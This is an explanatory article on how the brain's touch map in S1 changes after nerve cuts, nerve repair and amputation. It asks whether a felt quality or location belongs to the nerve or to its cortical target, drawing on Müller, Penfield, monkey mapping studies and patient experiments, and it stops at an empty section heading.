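# Cortical remapping after nerve injury, and whether felt qualities can be reassigned to different receptors

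## What would it mean to reassign a felt quality?

Reassigning a felt quality would mean getting signals from one kind of receptor to produce the kind of experience that normally comes from another, so that warming the skin felt cold, for example. Signals for each kind of sensation normally start at particular receptors, travel along particular nerve fibres and reach particular areas of the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. Light touch and cold, for instance, take different routes. A route can change when a cut nerve grows back to the wrong patch of skin, a surgeon joins a nerve to tissue it never served, or a biologist gives a cell a receptor molecule it would not normally make. Any feeling that remains afterwards may match the old arrangement or the new one. Whether anyone can reassign a felt quality depends on which part of the route determines what a sensation feels like, and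 physiologists have argued about that since the 1830s.

### One touch, followed to the cortex

When a fingertip brushes the edge of a table, the pressure squashes a Meissner corpuscle, a tiny capsule just below the skin's surface with a nerve ending coiled inside it. Anatomists call a structure like this an end organ. The word "receptor" is used more loosely, for the nerve ending, a whole sensory cell such as a cone in the eye, or the molecule that turns the stimulus into an electrical signal. In the corpuscle, that molecule is a channel in the membrane of the nerve ending. Stretching the membrane opens the channel and lets charged atoms in. If enough enter, the ending fires a burst of impulses.

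The impulses travel along an afferent fibre, a nerve fibre that carries signals towards the brain. The fibre runs up the arm in a nerve with thousands of others, enters the spinal cord and climbs the same side of the cord to the brainstem. There it connects to a second nerve cell, whose fibre crosses the midline and climbs to the thalamus, a cluster of relays deep in the brain. A third cell carries the signal on to the primary somatosensory cortex, or S1. Pain and temperature signals travel in thinner fibres, and they pass to a second cell and cross the midline soon after entering the cord. Signals from a touch and a chill on the same fingertip therefore travel in separate fibres and, for much of the way, in separate tracts.

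S1 is a strip of cortex just behind the central sulcus, the groove between the frontal and parietal lobes. StatPearls, a medical reference work, describes it as a map of the body, with the strip on each side of the brain handling touch on the opposite side of the body. The leg is at the inner end, between the two halves of the brain, and the trunk, arm, hand and face follow in roughly that order down the side. The map is detailed enough to separate individual fingers. *Review of functional and clinical relevance of intrinsic signal optical imaging* describes work in which Sato and colleagues stimulated the skin of the thumb and the little finger and saw responses in two separate places on the exposed cortex.

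Much of this picture goes back to the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield, whose data Catani (2017) reanalysed in *A little man of some importance*. Between 1928 and 1936 Penfield operated on 126 patients who were awake under local anaesthetic, so he could touch an electrode to the cortex and record what they felt or which part of them moved. In 1937 he and his colleague Edwin Boldrey pooled the records and drew the result as a homunculus, a little man with long fingers, a large mouth and an enormous tongue. Body parts with a richer nerve supply take up more of the map, whatever their actual size. The important result for present purposes is that a patient could feel something in the hand when nothing had happened to the hand. With the rest of the brain intact, activity that starts in the cortex is enough to give a sensation a location on the body.

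The drawing is much tidier than the data, though. Boldrey sketched 170 summary maps by hand, and the numbers do not always agree. Catani found 21 movement responses for the mouth and lips in the text, 64 in one figure and more than 100 in another. The maps of different body parts overlapped heavily, and many touch sensations came from stimulation in front of the central sulcus, outside S1. In single patients, surgeons often find that stimulating two widely separated points produces a feeling in the same body part, sometimes with a different part represented in between. Later measurements broadly support the general order of the map, according to *Cortical field maps across human sensory cortex*, a 2023 review. But "the hand area" is a region where the hand predominates, and its borders are indistinct even in a healthy brain.

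Cortical stimulation is also better evidence about where a sensation seems to be than about what it is like. *Engineering Artificial Somatosensation Through Cortical Stimulation in Humans* (2018) describes nine epilepsy patients who had grids of 64 small electrodes placed over the hand area of S1. The layout of the hand was consistent across most of them, but the sensations usually felt artificial, and only some resembled natural feelings in the skin or of the hand's position. Raising the current, lengthening the pulses or increasing their frequency generally produced a sensation of similar quality. In more than twenty years of exploring the cortex, Penfield found no area for pain. Two possible explanations for the artificial feel, which these experiments cannot distinguish, are that an electrode excites many cells at once in a pattern no real touch would produce, and that a position in S1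 does not by itself determine a sensation's quality.

### Four things that can change separately

Philosophers use the word quale (plural qualia) for what an experience is like for the person having it, such as the felt coldness of cold. The idea does not require any theory of the mind. The psychologist William James, in *Psychology* (1892), pointed out that schools for the blind taught refraction and the spectrum as thoroughly as ordinary schools did, but that their best pupil, if blind from birth, still lacked something any sighted baby has, which in these terms is the quale.

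In *Neural Plasticity and Consciousness* (2003), the philosophers Susan Hurley and Alva Noë distinguish two gaps between neural activity and experience. The absolute gap concerns why neural activity comes with any experience at all, and the comparative gap concerns why particular activity comes with one experience rather than another. Changed nerve routes bear on the comparative gap. They might show why a signal feels like touch rather than sight, or cold rather than warmth, without explaining why it feels like anything.

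Even the comparative question needs dividing, because a sensation has several features that need not change together. When someone holds a hand in cool water, the coldness is the felt quality, and the hand is the felt location. The sensation also has an intensity and is pleasant or unpleasant to some degree. Its pleasantness can change while the other features stay the same. For example, water that feels equally cold in the same hand can be pleasant on a hot afternoon and unpleasant after a walk in the snow.

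Felt location can also change without a change in quality. *Rewired animals and sensory substitution* (O'Regan, 2013) gives the example of a person writing with a pen, who feels the roughness of the paper at the pen's tip although the vibrations reach the skin at the fingers. In the rubber hand illusion, touches on a person's hidden hand seem within minutes to be on a visible rubber one. The sensation remains one of touch in both cases. A change in quality alone would be like the difference between a cool coin on the palm and a warm one on the same spot, if both were equally noticeable and equally neutral. A successful reassignment would have to produce that difference without changing the coin's temperature.

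Pain is hard to divide this way, since being unpleasant seems to be part of what pain is. Yet some patients on morphine say that their pain is still there but no longer bothers them, which suggests that even pain's felt quality can remain without the unpleasantness.

### Where is the label?

The German physiologist Johannes Müller (1801–1858) gave the classic account of what determines a sensation's felt quality, known as the law of specific nerve energies. *Realism without Tears I* (Isaac 2019) traces the law to two sets of observations. First, the same cause produces different sensations in different senses. An electric current makes the eye see a flash, the ear hear ringing and the tongue taste something. Second, different causes can produce the same sort of sensation in one sense, as when pressure on the eyeball produces colours, just as light does. Müller concluded that each sensory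 nerve is capable of "one determinate kind of sensation only", which can vary in strength and pleasantness without losing its specific character.

Müller worked with the traditional five senses, so he had to count pain as a kind of touch. Later physiologists kept his principle but applied it to the separate qualities within each sense. Natanson proposed in 1844 that each quality has its own nerves, though historians associate this reform mainly with Hermann von Helmholtz. On this view, the skin has different nerves for pressure, pain, heat and cold. This is close to what physiologists now call a labelled line, a pathway whose activity signals one quality whatever triggers it. Chilli burns, for example, because its active ingredient excites fibres that normally respond to harmful heat.

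The psychologist J. W. Bridges objected in 1912 that unusual stimuli do not produce the same sensations as ordinary ones, because people can always tell the difference. A battery on the tongue does taste very little like food. Isaac replies that people are sometimes fooled, as when they mistake a ringing in the ears for a hum outside, and that they can compare the two sorts of sensation using the same words. For example, the patch seen when pressing on an eyeball is recognisably purple. This reply seems right, but it shows only that the sensations are of the same kind, which is a weaker claim than saying they are the same. Somebody also has to judge how alike two feelings must be to count as one kind.

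The deeper problem with Müller's law is that it doesn't settle whether the label is in the nerve itself or in the part of the brain or spinal cord where the nerve ends. Müller said that nobody knew. Isaac points out that his evidence favoured the brain, since one patient had visions after losing an eye, and irritating a nerve fibre produced the same sensation at any point along its length. But physiologists had recently rejected phrenology, the theory that read character from bumps on the skull, and its rejection had also discredited the idea that different parts of the brain do different jobs. In an intact body the two answers can't be told apart, because each nerve is always connected to its own target.

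Müller explained the felt location of a sensation differently from its quality. He held that a sensation seems to be in the skin because such sensations ordinarily start there, which is also why an amputee can feel pain in a missing limb. If he was right, location is something like a habit, and it might be relearned even if quality cannot be.

By 1892 localisation was respectable again, and James held that the place excited in the cortex does more than anything else to determine what an adult feels. He thought the current was probably much the same in all nerve fibres, which merely transmit what the different end organs pick up. He imagined that if the outer end of the optic nerve were spliced to the ear, and that of the auditory nerve to the eye, we would "hear the lightning and see the thunder".

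This is the best-known thought experiment on the subject, but it does not resolve Müller's ambiguity. In the splice as James describes it, the eye drives the auditory nerve, which still runs to the hearing part of the brain, so the patient hears the lightning whether the label is in the nerve or in its target. To separate the two possibilities, the surgeon would have to cut further in and connect the optic nerve itself to the hearing area, which is how O'Regan retells the experiment. The patient should then see the lightning as before if the label is in the nerve, and hear it if the label is in the cortex.

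James also thought that the kind of current a nerve habitually delivers might gradually modify the cortex that receives it, and so change the resulting experience, though he expected the process to be "excessively slow". His answer for an adult on the day after the operation might therefore differ from his answer for an animal that grew up with its nerves crossed.

### Dominance and deference

Hurley and Noë turned this into a general scheme. Let A and B be two sources of input, and let 1 and 2 be the cortical areas they normally feed. Activity in area 1 normally goes with the A-feeling, and activity in area 2 with the B-feeling. Suppose area 2 loses its input from B and receives input from A instead. What does the person feel when A activates area 2?

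Hurley and Noë call the result cortical dominance if the area keeps its old kind of sensation (the B-feeling) despite its new input, and cortical deference if it takes on the kind typical of its new source (the A-feeling). Their main example of dominance is an amputee who feels a stroke on the face as a stroke on the missing arm as well. Their main example of deference is a blind Braille reader whose visual cortex seems to take part in feeling the dots. They think both outcomes occur, and they explain the difference by how input changes when the person moves.

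Touch on the face and touch on the arm are felt in different places, but both feel like touch. An amputee who feels a stroked cheek in the missing hand therefore shows dominance of felt location, which doesn't establish whether S1 would also preserve a felt quality. Input from A often continues to reach area 1 as well, so area 1 could be producing the A-feeling, and one has to find out what area 2 adds. The person might instead feel a mixture, something unfamiliar, or nothing.

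The scheme also covers only one stretch of the route. A sensation depends on a chain of links, and each of them could change:

- Stimulus to receptor. If a nerve ending acquires a different receptor molecule, a new stimulus can set off the old fibre.
- Receptor to fibre. A cut fibre can regrow into a different end organ, or a surgeon can lead a nerve to another patch of skin.
- Fibre to cortex. Signals can reach an area they did not previously drive, through surgery early in life or through existing connections that gain strength.
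- Cortex to behaviour. The wiring can stay as it was while the person learns to use the signals for something else, for instance to steer by a camera image pressed onto the skin.

On the labelled-line view, changing the receptor molecule or end organ should not change the felt quality, because the fibre and its target stay the same. Only a change in how fibres connect to cortex can show which of the two carries the label. If use determines quality instead, the quality should shift once the person interacts with the world differently, even if no nerve has moved. Real cases rarely involve only one of these changes. Losing a hand, for example, removes the receptors, cuts the fibres, deprives an area of cortex of its usual input and changes what the person does all day.

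### What counts as evidence

Nobody can measure a felt quality directly, so the evidence from people is mostly what they say, which depends on how someone asks. Patients who know which answer the experimenter hopes for may shift their answers towards it. There are few words for touch, so people use "tingling" for many different feelings. Someone whose nerve healed years ago has to compare the present sensation with a memory of the old one, and a person blind from birth has no memory of sight for comparison.

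The absence of a report is hard to interpret as well. In *Males but not females report genital sensations evoked by fixed-parameter stimulation* (2025), surgeons stimulated S1 in awake tumour patients and asked after each pulse train whether they had felt anything. Men reported genital sensations and women did not. The relevant cortex might lie elsewhere in women, the standard current might have been too weak to reach it, or some patients might have felt something and preferred not to mention it in an operating theatre. Reports are still the best evidence available, particularly when a patient describes something nobody suggested, or when a forced choice between two stimuli supports the description. But a forced choice shows only that the stimuli felt different, and they may have differed only in intensity.

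Animals cannot describe what they feel, but they can show that they tell two stimuli apart and which one they prefer. A mouse that avoids a cold floor behaves as if it finds the floor aversive, but its avoidance looks much the same whether the floor feels cold, burning or simply bad. Training can reveal somewhat more. O'Regan discusses ferrets in which surgeons had rerouted signals from the eye to the auditory cortex on one side of the brain. Using the normal side, the ferrets learned to respond one way to lights and another way to sounds. When lights then reached only the rewired side, the ferrets responded as they did to lights, so they grouped the new signals with light. Hurley and Noë count the ferrets as a case of deference, but concede that a sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that the quality changed, since the auditory cortex might have taken on the function of vision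 without its felt quality. The same doubt can extend to people. In the old puzzle of inverted qualia, two people say and do all the same things while their experiences of colour are swapped.

How much the ferrets' behaviour can prove about their experience depends partly on one's theory of felt qualities. O'Regan rejects the idea that cortex generates qualities, and holds that a quality consists in a way of interacting with the world. On this view, an animal sees if it uses its eyes as seeing animals do, and there is no further fact about its experience. If there is such a fact, the behaviour shows what the ferrets can do with light but not what their experience of it is like.

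## What happens to the brain's touch map when a nerve is cut and regrows?

If a surgeon cuts a nerve and ties off the end, the part of S1 that the nerve used to drive comes to respond to neighbouring skin. If the surgeon stitches the two ends together instead, the fibres grow back, but many reach the wrong patch of skin, and the map of the hand in S1 becomes fragmented. A touch on the index finger may then feel as if it is on the middle finger. The fragmented map may cause these errors, but nobody has yet shown that the patients with the most abnormal maps make the worst ones.

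### Mapping a hand in the cortex

To map the hand area of a monkey's S1, an experimenter lowers a fine electrode into the cortex of the anaesthetised animal and touches its skin with a probe until the cells near the electrode's tip fire. The patch of skin that makes a cell fire is called the cell's receptive field. The experimenter assigns that site to the patch of skin that drives the cells most strongly, then moves the electrode a fraction of a millimetre and repeats the process. *Cortical Representational Plasticity* (Merzenich, Recanzone and colleagues, 1988) presents maps that each took several hundred electrode penetrations. Most of these recordings come from area 3b, a strip within S1 that has its own map of the body, as does area 1, the strip next to it.

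Researchers assign each site on the map to its strongest input, so the map doesn't show weaker ones. A site assigned to the index finger may also receive weaker signals from the middle finger. If the index finger's signals stop, the site can switch to the middle finger on the map even if no connection has grown or strengthened.

### Cutting a nerve for good

In the early 1980s Michael Merzenich, Jon Kaas and colleagues cut the median nerve in adult owl monkeys and squirrel monkeys and tied off the end so it could not regrow. This nerve serves the palm side of the thumb, the index and middle fingers and half of the ring finger, and the nearby part of the palm. *Adult neuroplasticity employs developmental mechanisms*, a 2023 review, lists two advantages of this design. Cutting a single nerve removes input from a precisely known part of the map, and these small monkeys have fairly smooth brains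 with the hand area on the surface, so the experimenters could find the same sites again months later.

Accounts of the first few hours differ. According to *Against cortical reorganisation*, the new input appears instantly, with large, overlapping and disorderly receptive fields. *Mapping the consequence of peripheral nerve transection and repair on brain organisation* (Weber, 2024) describes a "black hole" that at first responded to nothing. The 1988 review by Merzenich and colleagues probably reconciles the two, since it describes a takeover that begins almost immediately and usually finishes within a few days. Most of the new input came from the backs of the same fingers, which other nerves serve. A few sites responded to other parts of the hand or to the face.

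The map then kept changing for weeks. The silent area shrank but also moved, so sites that had recovered sometimes fell silent again. Receptive fields became smaller and more orderly, and in a monkey followed for 144 days they eventually overlapped about as much as in a normal map. According to *Topographic reorganization of somatosensory cortical areas 3b and 1 in adult monkeys* (1983), the map of the surrounding skin completely filled the median nerve's zone by two to nine months after the cut, and it included some skin that had not been represented there before.

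Inputs seemed able to spread only a limited distance. When Merzenich and colleagues amputated two of a monkey's fingers, part of the cortical zone that had served them stayed silent, and no patch of skin shifted on the map by more than about 0.7 mm. Across all their experiments, shifts in area 3b were usually below 1 mm and reached 2 mm at most. They thought anatomy explained this limit, because an input could take over only sites it already reached, and a single fibre from the thalamus can branch over 2 mm of cortex or slightly more.

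In 1991 Tim Pons and colleagues broke that limit. They recorded from macaques in which surgeons had cut the sensory roots of the spinal nerves serving one arm more than a decade earlier. The cortex that should have responded to the arm and hand responded to the face instead, mostly the chin and lower jaw, and the face's input had spread over 10 to 14 mm. Thalamic fibres that branch over 2 mm can't account for that. (Whether a hand area that responds to the chin has also changed its function is a separate dispute, mostly about amputees.)

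### Where the new input comes from

Physiologists have proposed four mechanisms, and more than one could operate after the same injury. The quickest is unmasking, in which existing connections become effective once the dominant input stops. The main evidence for it is the speed of the change, since nerve fibres can't grow new branches in minutes. Weber describes experiments in which Calford and Tweedale amputated the thumb of flying foxes (large bats). Cells in the thumb's zone immediately responded to large areas of the remaining wing and arm, and their receptive fields then shrank within eight days.

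Experiments in cats give more direct evidence of hidden connections. Cells in the cortex normally inhibit one another with a chemical called GABA. When experimenters injected cats' S1 with bicuculline, a drug that blocks GABA's receptors, receptive fields on the hindpaw grew about eightfold on average. Stimulating the added skin excited the cells as strongly as stimulating the original skin did. The cats had no nerve injury, so the connections from the added skin must have been there already.

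Unmasking doesn't explain why a map goes on changing for months. Connections between nerve cells can also become stronger or weaker depending on how the cells fire, and two kinds of experiment show this happening with the nerves intact. In one, surgeons sewed two of an adult owl monkey's fingers together, so that they always moved and touched things together. Seven months later, a broad band of cortex between the two fingers' zones responded to both. It still did after the surgeons separated the fingers, so the cause wasn't the probe tugging on shared skin.

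In the other kind of experiment, owl monkeys spent three to four months touching a grooved rotating disk with the tip of the index finger. *Reconciling Homeostatic and Use-Dependent Plasticity in the Context of Somatosensory Deprivation* (2015) reports that the finger's territory on the map grew from 0.32 to 0.92 mm², but only if the monkey paid attention to the task. The map gradually becomes more orderly after a nerve is cut, and this looks like the same process, though the growth of new branches could also contribute.

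Such growth, or sprouting, is the third candidate. Raccoons make a useful comparison with monkeys because, as Merzenich and colleagues note, inputs from different digits hardly overlap in a raccoon's cortex. In *Reorganization of raccoon somatosensory cortex following removal of the fifth digit* (1982), the missing digit's zone was almost completely unresponsive two weeks after the amputation. By eight weeks many sites responded to strong stimulation over large areas of the hand, and by sixteen weeks they responded more readily and to smaller areas, mainly on the neighbouring digit. Recovery may have taken months because there was little existing input to unmask. Florence and colleagues later found extensive sprouting in the cortex of macaques that had lost a forelimb, but this doesn't prove that the new branches carry the new input.

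The fourth possibility is that the important change happens below the cortex. Touch fibres from the hand end in the cuneate nucleus, a relay in the brainstem, and the relay for the face lies beside it. The two relays are so compact that a millimetre or two of growth between them could produce a shift of 10 mm or more in the cortex. In 2000, Jain and colleagues found face fibres growing into the cuneate nucleus of injured monkeys.

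*Are the mechanisms driving somatosensory reorganization cortical or subcortical?* (de Oliveira and Miranda, 2014) discusses an experiment in monkeys that distinguished changes in the cortex from changes in the brainstem. The experimenters cut the dorsal columns, which carry touch signals up the spinal cord, and waited until chin input had spread into the hand area of the cortex. They then silenced the cortex's normal chin area with a local anaesthetic. The hand area responded to the chin as before, so those signals were not coming through the normal chin area. When they instead silenced the cuneate nucleus, in the brainstem, the hand area stopped responding to the chin completely, while the normal chin area still responded. For this injury, at least, the change in the cortex's touch map came from a change in the brainstem.

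De Oliveira and Miranda doubt that the result applies to every injury. These monkeys could still move the arm, so signals from the movement areas may have kept the hand area active and prevented sprouting there. An amputee's hand area would lack those signals. A 2026 paper, *Somatotopic Organization of the Ventroposterior Nucleus of the Thalamus in Macaque Monkeys*, finds that the thalamus and cortex usually show the same remapping after an injury, but allows that the cortex plays some part in shaping it.

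A cut nerve in the hand is a smaller injury than either of these. *Altered expression of reorganized inputs as they ascend* describes how the remapping after such a cut stays within the same body part and appears in the cuneate nucleus, the thalamus and the cortex. Recordings from S1 alone therefore can't show where the change began. Unmasking is a good explanation for the first few days after the median nerve is cut, but the later changes could come from any of these levels.

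### Crushed nerves and cut nerves

Each fibre in a nerve runs inside its own thin tube. A crush can break the fibre but leave the tube intact. The part of the fibre beyond the break then dies, and the stump grows back along the tube to its original end organ. Weber places injuries that spare the tubes in the two mildest of five grades, with little or no lasting impairment. In 1983 John Wall, Daniel Felleman and Jon Kaas reported that the normal cortical map also returned in monkeys after a crushed nerve had regrown.

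Cutting a nerve severs both its fibres and the tubes that enclose them. A surgeon using a microscope can line up the bundles of fibres inside the nerve, but not the thousands of separate tubes. A regrowing fibre enters whichever tube it meets, and that tube may lead to a different finger or to another kind of end organ. Some fibres miss the tubes and form a neuroma, a tangle of nerve endings in the surrounding tissue.

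Wall and colleagues cut and immediately repaired the median nerve in four adult owl monkeys, then tracked the touch map for up to 322 days. At first, neighbouring skin took over the silenced cortical zone, as it does after a permanent cut. When the regrowing fibres reached the skin, the median nerve's territory reappeared in small, isolated patches, which spread until the nerve had regained nearly the whole zone.

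The restored map was badly out of order, however. Neighbouring areas of skin activated separate patches of cortex, and widely separated areas of the hand activated the same patch. Some cells had as many as five separate receptive fields, sometimes on different fingers. Many sites still responded to a single small area, and some of these were in the right place. Crushing a nerve also silences the cortex for a time, but the normal map still returns, so most of the disorder after a cut is probably due to where the fibres end up.

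The new wiring in the hand explains most of the change in the brain's touch map, but perhaps not all of it. Weber points out that areas 3b and 1 had comparable maps before the cut and markedly different ones afterwards. If both maps merely reflected the new wiring, they should have been scrambled in the same way. Something in the brain must also have shaped at least one of them, though this doesn't show that the change was useful to the monkey.

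### Exchanging two fingers' fibres

Suppose ten fibres serve the tip of the index finger and ten serve the tip of the middle finger, and each set runs to its own patch of cortex. After a cut, some of the index fibres grow into the middle finger, and an equal number of middle fibres grow into the index finger. No connection in the brain changes. The table shows how many fibres from each finger would bring signals to the old index patch, and which finger an experimenter would assign that patch to.

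| Fibres exchanged | Active in the old index patch when the index finger is touched | Active there when the middle finger is touched | Finger shown on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | Index |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | Index |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | Middle |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | Middle |

Exchanging three fibres makes nearly a third of the wiring wrong but leaves the map looking normal, while exchanging six makes the two fingers swap places on it. A real patch contains many sites with different mixtures of fibres, so some would swap and others would not, producing a patchwork.

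If the regrowing nerve fibres of the index and middle fingers all swapped places, the order of fingers across the cortex would be thumb, middle, index, ring and little. If a sensation's felt location depends on the fibre and the cortex it reaches, a touch on the index finger should then feel as if it is on the middle finger. It should feel as if it is on the index finger if the patient has relearned where the signals come from. Recordings from the cortex would show the same order in either case. If only some of the fibres swapped, one touch could also feel as if it were in two places.

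### Touch in the wrong place

Patients do report feelings like these. Weber describes touches that seem to be some distance from their true position, on another finger, spread over a wide area, or in two places at once. The surgeon Hawkins argued in 1948 that mislocalised touch is a good sign, because it shows that fibres have grown back. In two of his cases, apparently normal localisation meant that the nerve was not regenerating.

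To measure the errors, Weber touched the fingertips of 18 patients who had cut the median nerve, the ulnar nerve (which serves the little-finger side of the hand) or both. The patients could not see the hand, and they marked where they felt each touch on a photograph of it. They were clearly less accurate than 33 healthy volunteers, but only on fingers that the injured nerve served. Weber, Marshall and colleagues (2026) analysed a later group of 19 patients in *Cutting a nerve of the hand alters the organization of digit maps*. Errors on the repaired hand were roughly 3 to 9 mm larger than on healthy hands, whose fingertips usually locate touch to within a few millimetres.

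Feeling the touch on the wrong finger was much less common. Most patients did this no more often than healthy people, who also sometimes confuse the middle and ring fingers. The exceptions were three of the 18 patients, who felt the touch on the wrong finger or on the palm in 27%, 40% and 50% of trials.

In an earlier experiment, Braune and Schady found normal localisation at the fingertips and suggested that the brain had compensated where accuracy matters most. *Touch localization after nerve repair in the hand*, the published version of Weber's localisation experiment, disputes this. Braune and Schady's patients looked at their skin while marking it with a pen, so they could compare how the touch felt with how the pen felt, and each fingertip was tested only once. The newer method avoids both problems, so its finding of lasting errors is more convincing.

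The misrouted fibres themselves could account for these errors. In 1981, Hallin and colleagues recorded signals in patients' regrown nerves, before they reached the brain, and found that the fibres responded to scattered patches of skin. The same patients made many localisation errors, but nobody checked whether the errors matched the scattered patches in detail.

Stimulating a nerve directly is a better way to test whether the brain still assigns its signals to the skin it originally served. Schady and colleagues placed electrodes in eight patients' nerves above the elbow, closer to the brain than the repair. The fibres there had their old connections to the brain but new endings in the skin. When one bundle was stimulated, patients felt something in the compact area that a bundle normally serves, such as the neighbouring sides of two fingers. If they had relearned where the signals came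 from, the feelings should have been scattered over the hand. Moore obtained similar results in ten patients. She and Schady tested nine of them repeatedly, up to 61 weeks after the injury, and found no change.

This is the strongest evidence here that an adult's nerve fibre keeps its felt location after its far end has moved. The comparison was only qualitative, and an electrode in a bundle excites a group of fibres, so a small amount of relearning could have gone undetected. Moore also concluded that the scrambled maps in monkeys might simply reflect the misrouted fibres and have no functional importance of their own.

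### Do the maps predict the errors?

Weber and colleagues used functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity, because researchers can't put hundreds of electrodes into a patient's cortex. They vibrated each fingertip in turn in 21 patients with repaired nerves and 30 healthy people, and measured how different the patterns of activity in S1 were for every pair of fingers. In healthy people, the patterns are more alike for neighbouring fingers than for distant ones. This arrangement is so regular that the team could score how typical each patient's map was.

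On average, the fingers were as distinct in the patients' cortex as in healthy people's. But the relations between the fingers' representations had changed, especially those involving the middle finger, and individual patients' maps were less typical. Patients with median nerve injuries had less typical maps than those with only an ulnar injury, as expected if misrouted fibres were responsible, because the median nerve serves more of the hand. S1 also responded more strongly to the repaired hand than to a healthy one, even though the repaired hand was less sensitive. Weber and colleagues attribute the stronger response to weaker inhibition in the cortex.

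Misrouted fibres can't easily explain why the map of the uninjured hand was also less typical. Patients may have started using both hands differently after the injury, and habitual use affects the map, but the team had no record of how they used their hands at home.

The comparison with mislocalised touch was inconclusive. Patients who made larger errors within a finger didn't reliably have less typical maps (correlation −0.28). The correlation for touches felt on the wrong finger was −0.50, in the predicted direction, but was not statistically significant after correcting for two comparisons. Map typicality was practically unrelated to a standard clinical score of sensation and hand function.

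This doesn't show that the map is unimportant, because the scans compared one finger with another, whereas the localisation test was best at detecting errors within a finger. Only four patients felt touches on the wrong finger more often than healthy people did, so there was very little variation in which to find a correlation. One of them regularly felt touches to the index finger on the middle finger, and sometimes the reverse. In that patient's cortex, the index and middle fingers were unusually hard to tell apart, as would be expected if the two fingers had exchanged some nerve fibres. But the thumb and little finger were unusually distinct, which such an exchange wouldn't explain.

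### Age and retraining

Children recover much better than adults. According to Weber, people who cut a nerve before about age 10 to 12 usually regain full function, but people injured later usually don't. Chemnitz and colleagues found reduced nerve signals both in people injured as children and in people injured as adolescents. But the childhood group had better sensation, and touching the repaired hand activated about as much of their cortex as in healthy people. This suggests that the brain, rather than better nerve regrowth, accounts for a large part of the difference, though the extent of activity doesn't show whether the fingers were mapped in the right order.

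Recovery also continues for at least five years after a repair, although measured nerve conduction stops improving after about two. Therapists try to aid recovery with sensory re-education, in which a patient typically watches a touch on the hand, attends to how it feels and then tries to recognise it with closed eyes. In 1926, Stopford already thought such training could reduce errors caused by fibres reaching the wrong endings.

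If he was right, training need not restore the map. The patient with exchanged fingers would only have to learn that activity in the old middle-finger patch now means a touch on the index finger. Weber and colleagues suggest that re-education may work by making an altered map stable and usable, but their experiment didn't test this. The idea fits Müller's view that felt location is a kind of habit. Even so, a patient could learn to name the right finger while still feeling the touch on the wrong one, and would then be scored as recovered on a localisation test. Stimulating the nerves of adults who were injured as small children would be more informative, since they might feel a regrown fibre's signals at its new finger.

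Felt quality is harder to assess after these repairs. A fibre may regrow into a different kind of end organ from the one it once served, so a repaired hand contains, by accident, the kind of swap that would test a labelled line. During the scans, all the patients felt the vibration on all five fingers and none found it painful, but some said that touch on the repaired skin was "unusual". Fibres connected to the wrong kind of end organ could cause this, but so could having fewer working fibres, or an unfamiliar pattern of signals from correctly connected ones.

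## Does the hand area change its function after an amputation?

The hand area probably doesn't change its function after an amputation in adults. People who have lost an arm can still activate the hand area of S1 in a nearly normal pattern by trying to move their missing fingers. Electrically stimulating the hand area also produces feelings in the hand in people who lost normal sensation there through a spinal injury. But since the early 1990s, many neuroscientists have believed that the face takes over the hand area after an amputation, and that this explains phantom pain and why some amputees report feeling a touch on the cheek in their missing hand.

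After an amputation, the cut nerves still run from the stump to the spinal cord, but they have no hand to grow back into. The hand area therefore can't develop the scrambled map of the fingers that occurs when nerves regrow into a repaired hand. If the area's function changes, the cause must be signals from other parts of the body, or changes in the brain and spinal cord.

### A touch on the cheek

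Most amputees still feel the missing limb. In *Reassessing referral of touch following peripheral deafferentation*, Amoruso, Terhune and colleagues (2023) describe these sensations as typically itching, tingling or numbness. Touching the stump often triggers them, probably because fibres that once served the hand have grown into the skin there. V. S. Ramachandran and colleagues described a much stranger effect in a few patients, who felt touches to the face in the phantom hand as well as on the face. In most of them, touching neighbouring points on the face produced feelings in neighbouring fingers. In some cases, hot water on the face felt warm on the phantom hand.

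Others had reported similar cases decades earlier, as *The functional significance of cortical reorganization* points out, but Ramachandran offered a new explanation. The hand area in S1 lies between those of the face and the upper arm, and Pons had just found that the hand area of macaques responded to touch on the chin. Ramachandran proposed that in amputees, too, signals from the face and upper arm spread into the hand area, which had lost its input from the hand, and produced a feeling in the missing hand.

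This explanation requires the hand area to keep part of its old function. If it had become a face area in every respect, patients would feel the touch only on the face. "Takeover" can mean that new signals drive the area or that the area does a new job. If Ramachandran's patients described their sensations accurately, their reports are evidence for new signals and against a new job, which makes them a case of dominance for felt location. Hot water on the face felt warm in the hand, so the felt quality stayed the same when the location changed. A change in the touch map alone wouldn't obviously explain this, because temperature signals travel separately from touch for much of the way to the brain.

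Referred sensations also occur after spinal cord injuries, when touching skin that still has feeling can produce a sensation in a numb part of the body. In 2000, Christopher Moore and colleagues used functional MRI in people with such injuries to test whether cortical remapping was responsible. Leemhuis, De Gennaro and Pazzaglia (2019) reviewed this field in *Disconnected Body Representation* and concluded that changes in the brain's body maps are strongly related to altered sensations, but that nerves outside the brain also contribute. This association doesn't show that the change in the cortex causes the sensation, since both might result from a change lower in the nervous system.

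The other influential finding came in 1995, when Herta Flor and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.93 between the amount of cortical reorganisation in arm amputees and the severity of their phantom pain. They found no such correlation for painless phantom sensations. Together with Ramachandran's cases, this made it seem that patients could feel cortical takeover, sometimes as pain.

### How reliable are the reports?

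Ramachandran's patients knew that the experimenter was interested in their phantom hands. Amoruso and colleagues therefore tested how much expectation could contribute. They compared 18 amputees who had phantom sensations with 22 two-handed people and 19 people born with only one hand, none of whom had ever felt a phantom. Small motors vibrated against ten places on the body, five of them on the face. The experimenters falsely told everyone that some vibrations would excite a newly discovered type of nerve fibre and might cause a second feeling, most often in the hands. They also said that a red circle on a screen would mark the vibrations most likely to do this. After each vibration, participants pressed a pedal to report whether they had felt one sensation or more, and if more, in which hand.

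Vibrations on many parts of the body led the amputees to report feelings in the phantom hand. But they reported referred sensations about as often in the intact hand, and the other groups reported them about as often as the amputees did. Earlier experimenters had also triggered phantom sensations from the feet, whose territory in S1 is far from the hand's. In scans of the same participants, the activity from moving the face and the phantom thumb was no more similar than the activity from moving the face and thumb in two-handed people, even in one amputee who reported referred sensations very often.

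These results show that the number of reports is poor evidence for remapping. They cast less doubt on the report of a patient who, while shaving, is surprised by a tingling in the missing hand. The experimenters deliberately raised everyone's expectations, which could have hidden a real difference between the groups. Suggestion can also produce genuine feelings as well as false reports. The experiment didn't test warmth, and because participants reported only which hand they felt, it also didn't test Ramachandran's most striking claim, that particular points on the face correspond to particular fingers.

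### How a map can change when the cells do not

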